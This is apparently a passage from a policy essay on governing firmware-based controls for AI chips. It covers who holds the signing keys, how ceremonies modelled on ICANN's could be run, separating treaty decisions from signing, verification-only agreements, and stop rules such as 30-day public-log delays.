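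Hostile holders could also use their position to bargain over unrelated issues such as tariffs. Partly because of this danger, Aarne and Petrie would let a fraction of the approvers extend the current firmware.

Choosing holders from rival countries still leaves out other countries. A fourth country that bought the chips would have to follow rules it had no part in approving. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc and act as a single approver, which would give them a veto if every approver had to sign. But if the bloc were one of ten holders and five signatures were enough, the others could approve rules over its objection, even if it attended every ceremony.

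*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that hardware controls belonging to a single company or country could entrench its power, and cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Countries may nonetheless start with such controls. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export from the United States. If such a requirement led to operating licences controlled by one American agency, the agency could broadcast every signing, but foreign customers would hold no share of the signing key that they could withhold.

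### Deciding and signing

The officers at a root key ceremony approve keys as routine maintenance, and nearly everyone wants them to succeed. The same procedure may fail under the pressure on the nine holders, who would approve rules about who may train which models, with billions of dollars and perhaps military advantage at stake.

One solution is to separate the decision from the signing. A treaty body would debate and adopt the rules, and the holders would check only that the firmware matched them. They could refuse to sign because of a broken seal or a mismatched hash, but not because they disliked the policy. Ceremonies would then be more routine, and a refusal would clearly indicate a problem with the firmware or the ceremony. But the holders could no longer block a bad rule that the treaty body had properly adopted.

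This seems a tradeoff worth making. A holder who can refuse for any reason is in effect a legislator, and good record-keeping does not give nine appointees the right to make laws for an industry. But the tradeoff means the ceremony can't make the rules themselves legitimate, and a faithful copy of the treaty body's decision will not persuade people who reject that body's authority.

The separation would also be hard to maintain, because code may not capture a rule exactly. Aarne and Petrie explain that a chip can't always detect whether a computation is dangerous, since the danger may depend on how people later use the results. Someone would have to choose a technical substitute, such as a limit on the number of operations, and the holders could disagree in good faith about whether it matched what the treaty body meant.

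Frequent signing causes another problem. Buterin's three bodies would need 52 ceremonies a year, compared with ICANN's usual four, and would probably soon be signing from their own offices, as Sigstore's key holders do. They could sign a quarter's messages at once, but then anyone who held those messages could keep the chips running for up to three months after the bodies had decided to stop them. That is too slow for a system that has to respond within days. The flexHEG plans have a similar delay.

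Countries could also avoid giving anyone this power. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements based only on verification, in which devices would report what they had done, but no group of key holders could change what the devices were able to do. A country that caught a rival cheating would respond in some other way, such as by abandoning the limits itself. They think this would probably be more stable than rules enforced by the chips, because those rules would force a country to find a way around its own chips before it could catch up with a rival that cheated. A verification-only agreement would still need trustworthy measurement keys, but not the firmware key, which most needs a ceremony to justify it.

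### Rules for stopping

A televised signing ceremony could make concentrated power look more accountable than it is. If nine representatives sign in front of their flags on live television, many viewers will assume they are seeing checks and balances, even if five of the nine key holders answer to two governments that settled the matter the night before. In that case, the public might be safer if the two governments had to act openly in their own names.

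No ceremony can rule this out, but organisers can accept rules that would sometimes stop them from going ahead. They could publish a list of faults, such as an unexplained number on a counter or a missing country, and require participants to halt if any fault occurred, with no exceptions.

People will follow a stop rule only if they can tolerate the delay. If the firmware expired in two days, participants would feel enormous pressure to overlook a torn bag. ICANN holds its ceremonies weeks before it needs the signatures. Holders of three-month firmware could meet six weeks before it expired, which would leave time to investigate a fault and try again. If the second attempt also failed, they could extend the old version at a separate public meeting.

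An independent auditor could test whether participants notice faults by sometimes changing a digit in a hash or swapping a seal during rehearsals, without warning them. The auditor would then publish the results. If participants caught only six of ten planted faults, viewers would know that a lack of objections was weak evidence that a ceremony had gone correctly. Electric Coin Company set a partial precedent in 2016 when it hired Derek Hinch as a secret attacker.

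Five holders who can sign a file can also ignore a written rule, so the devices should enforce as many of the rules as possible. Resolvers already wait 30 days before they trust a new root key. AI chips could reject ordinary firmware until its hash had been in a public log for 30 days. This would combine Buterin's proof of publication with the secure clock that Petrie and Aarne want in each device. If the same rule applied to extensions, a few holders could not secretly extend the old version for their own data centres, because the chips would reject the extension until it had been public for 30 days. The chips would need a reliable way to recognise the real log, and someone would have to hold the keys for that too.
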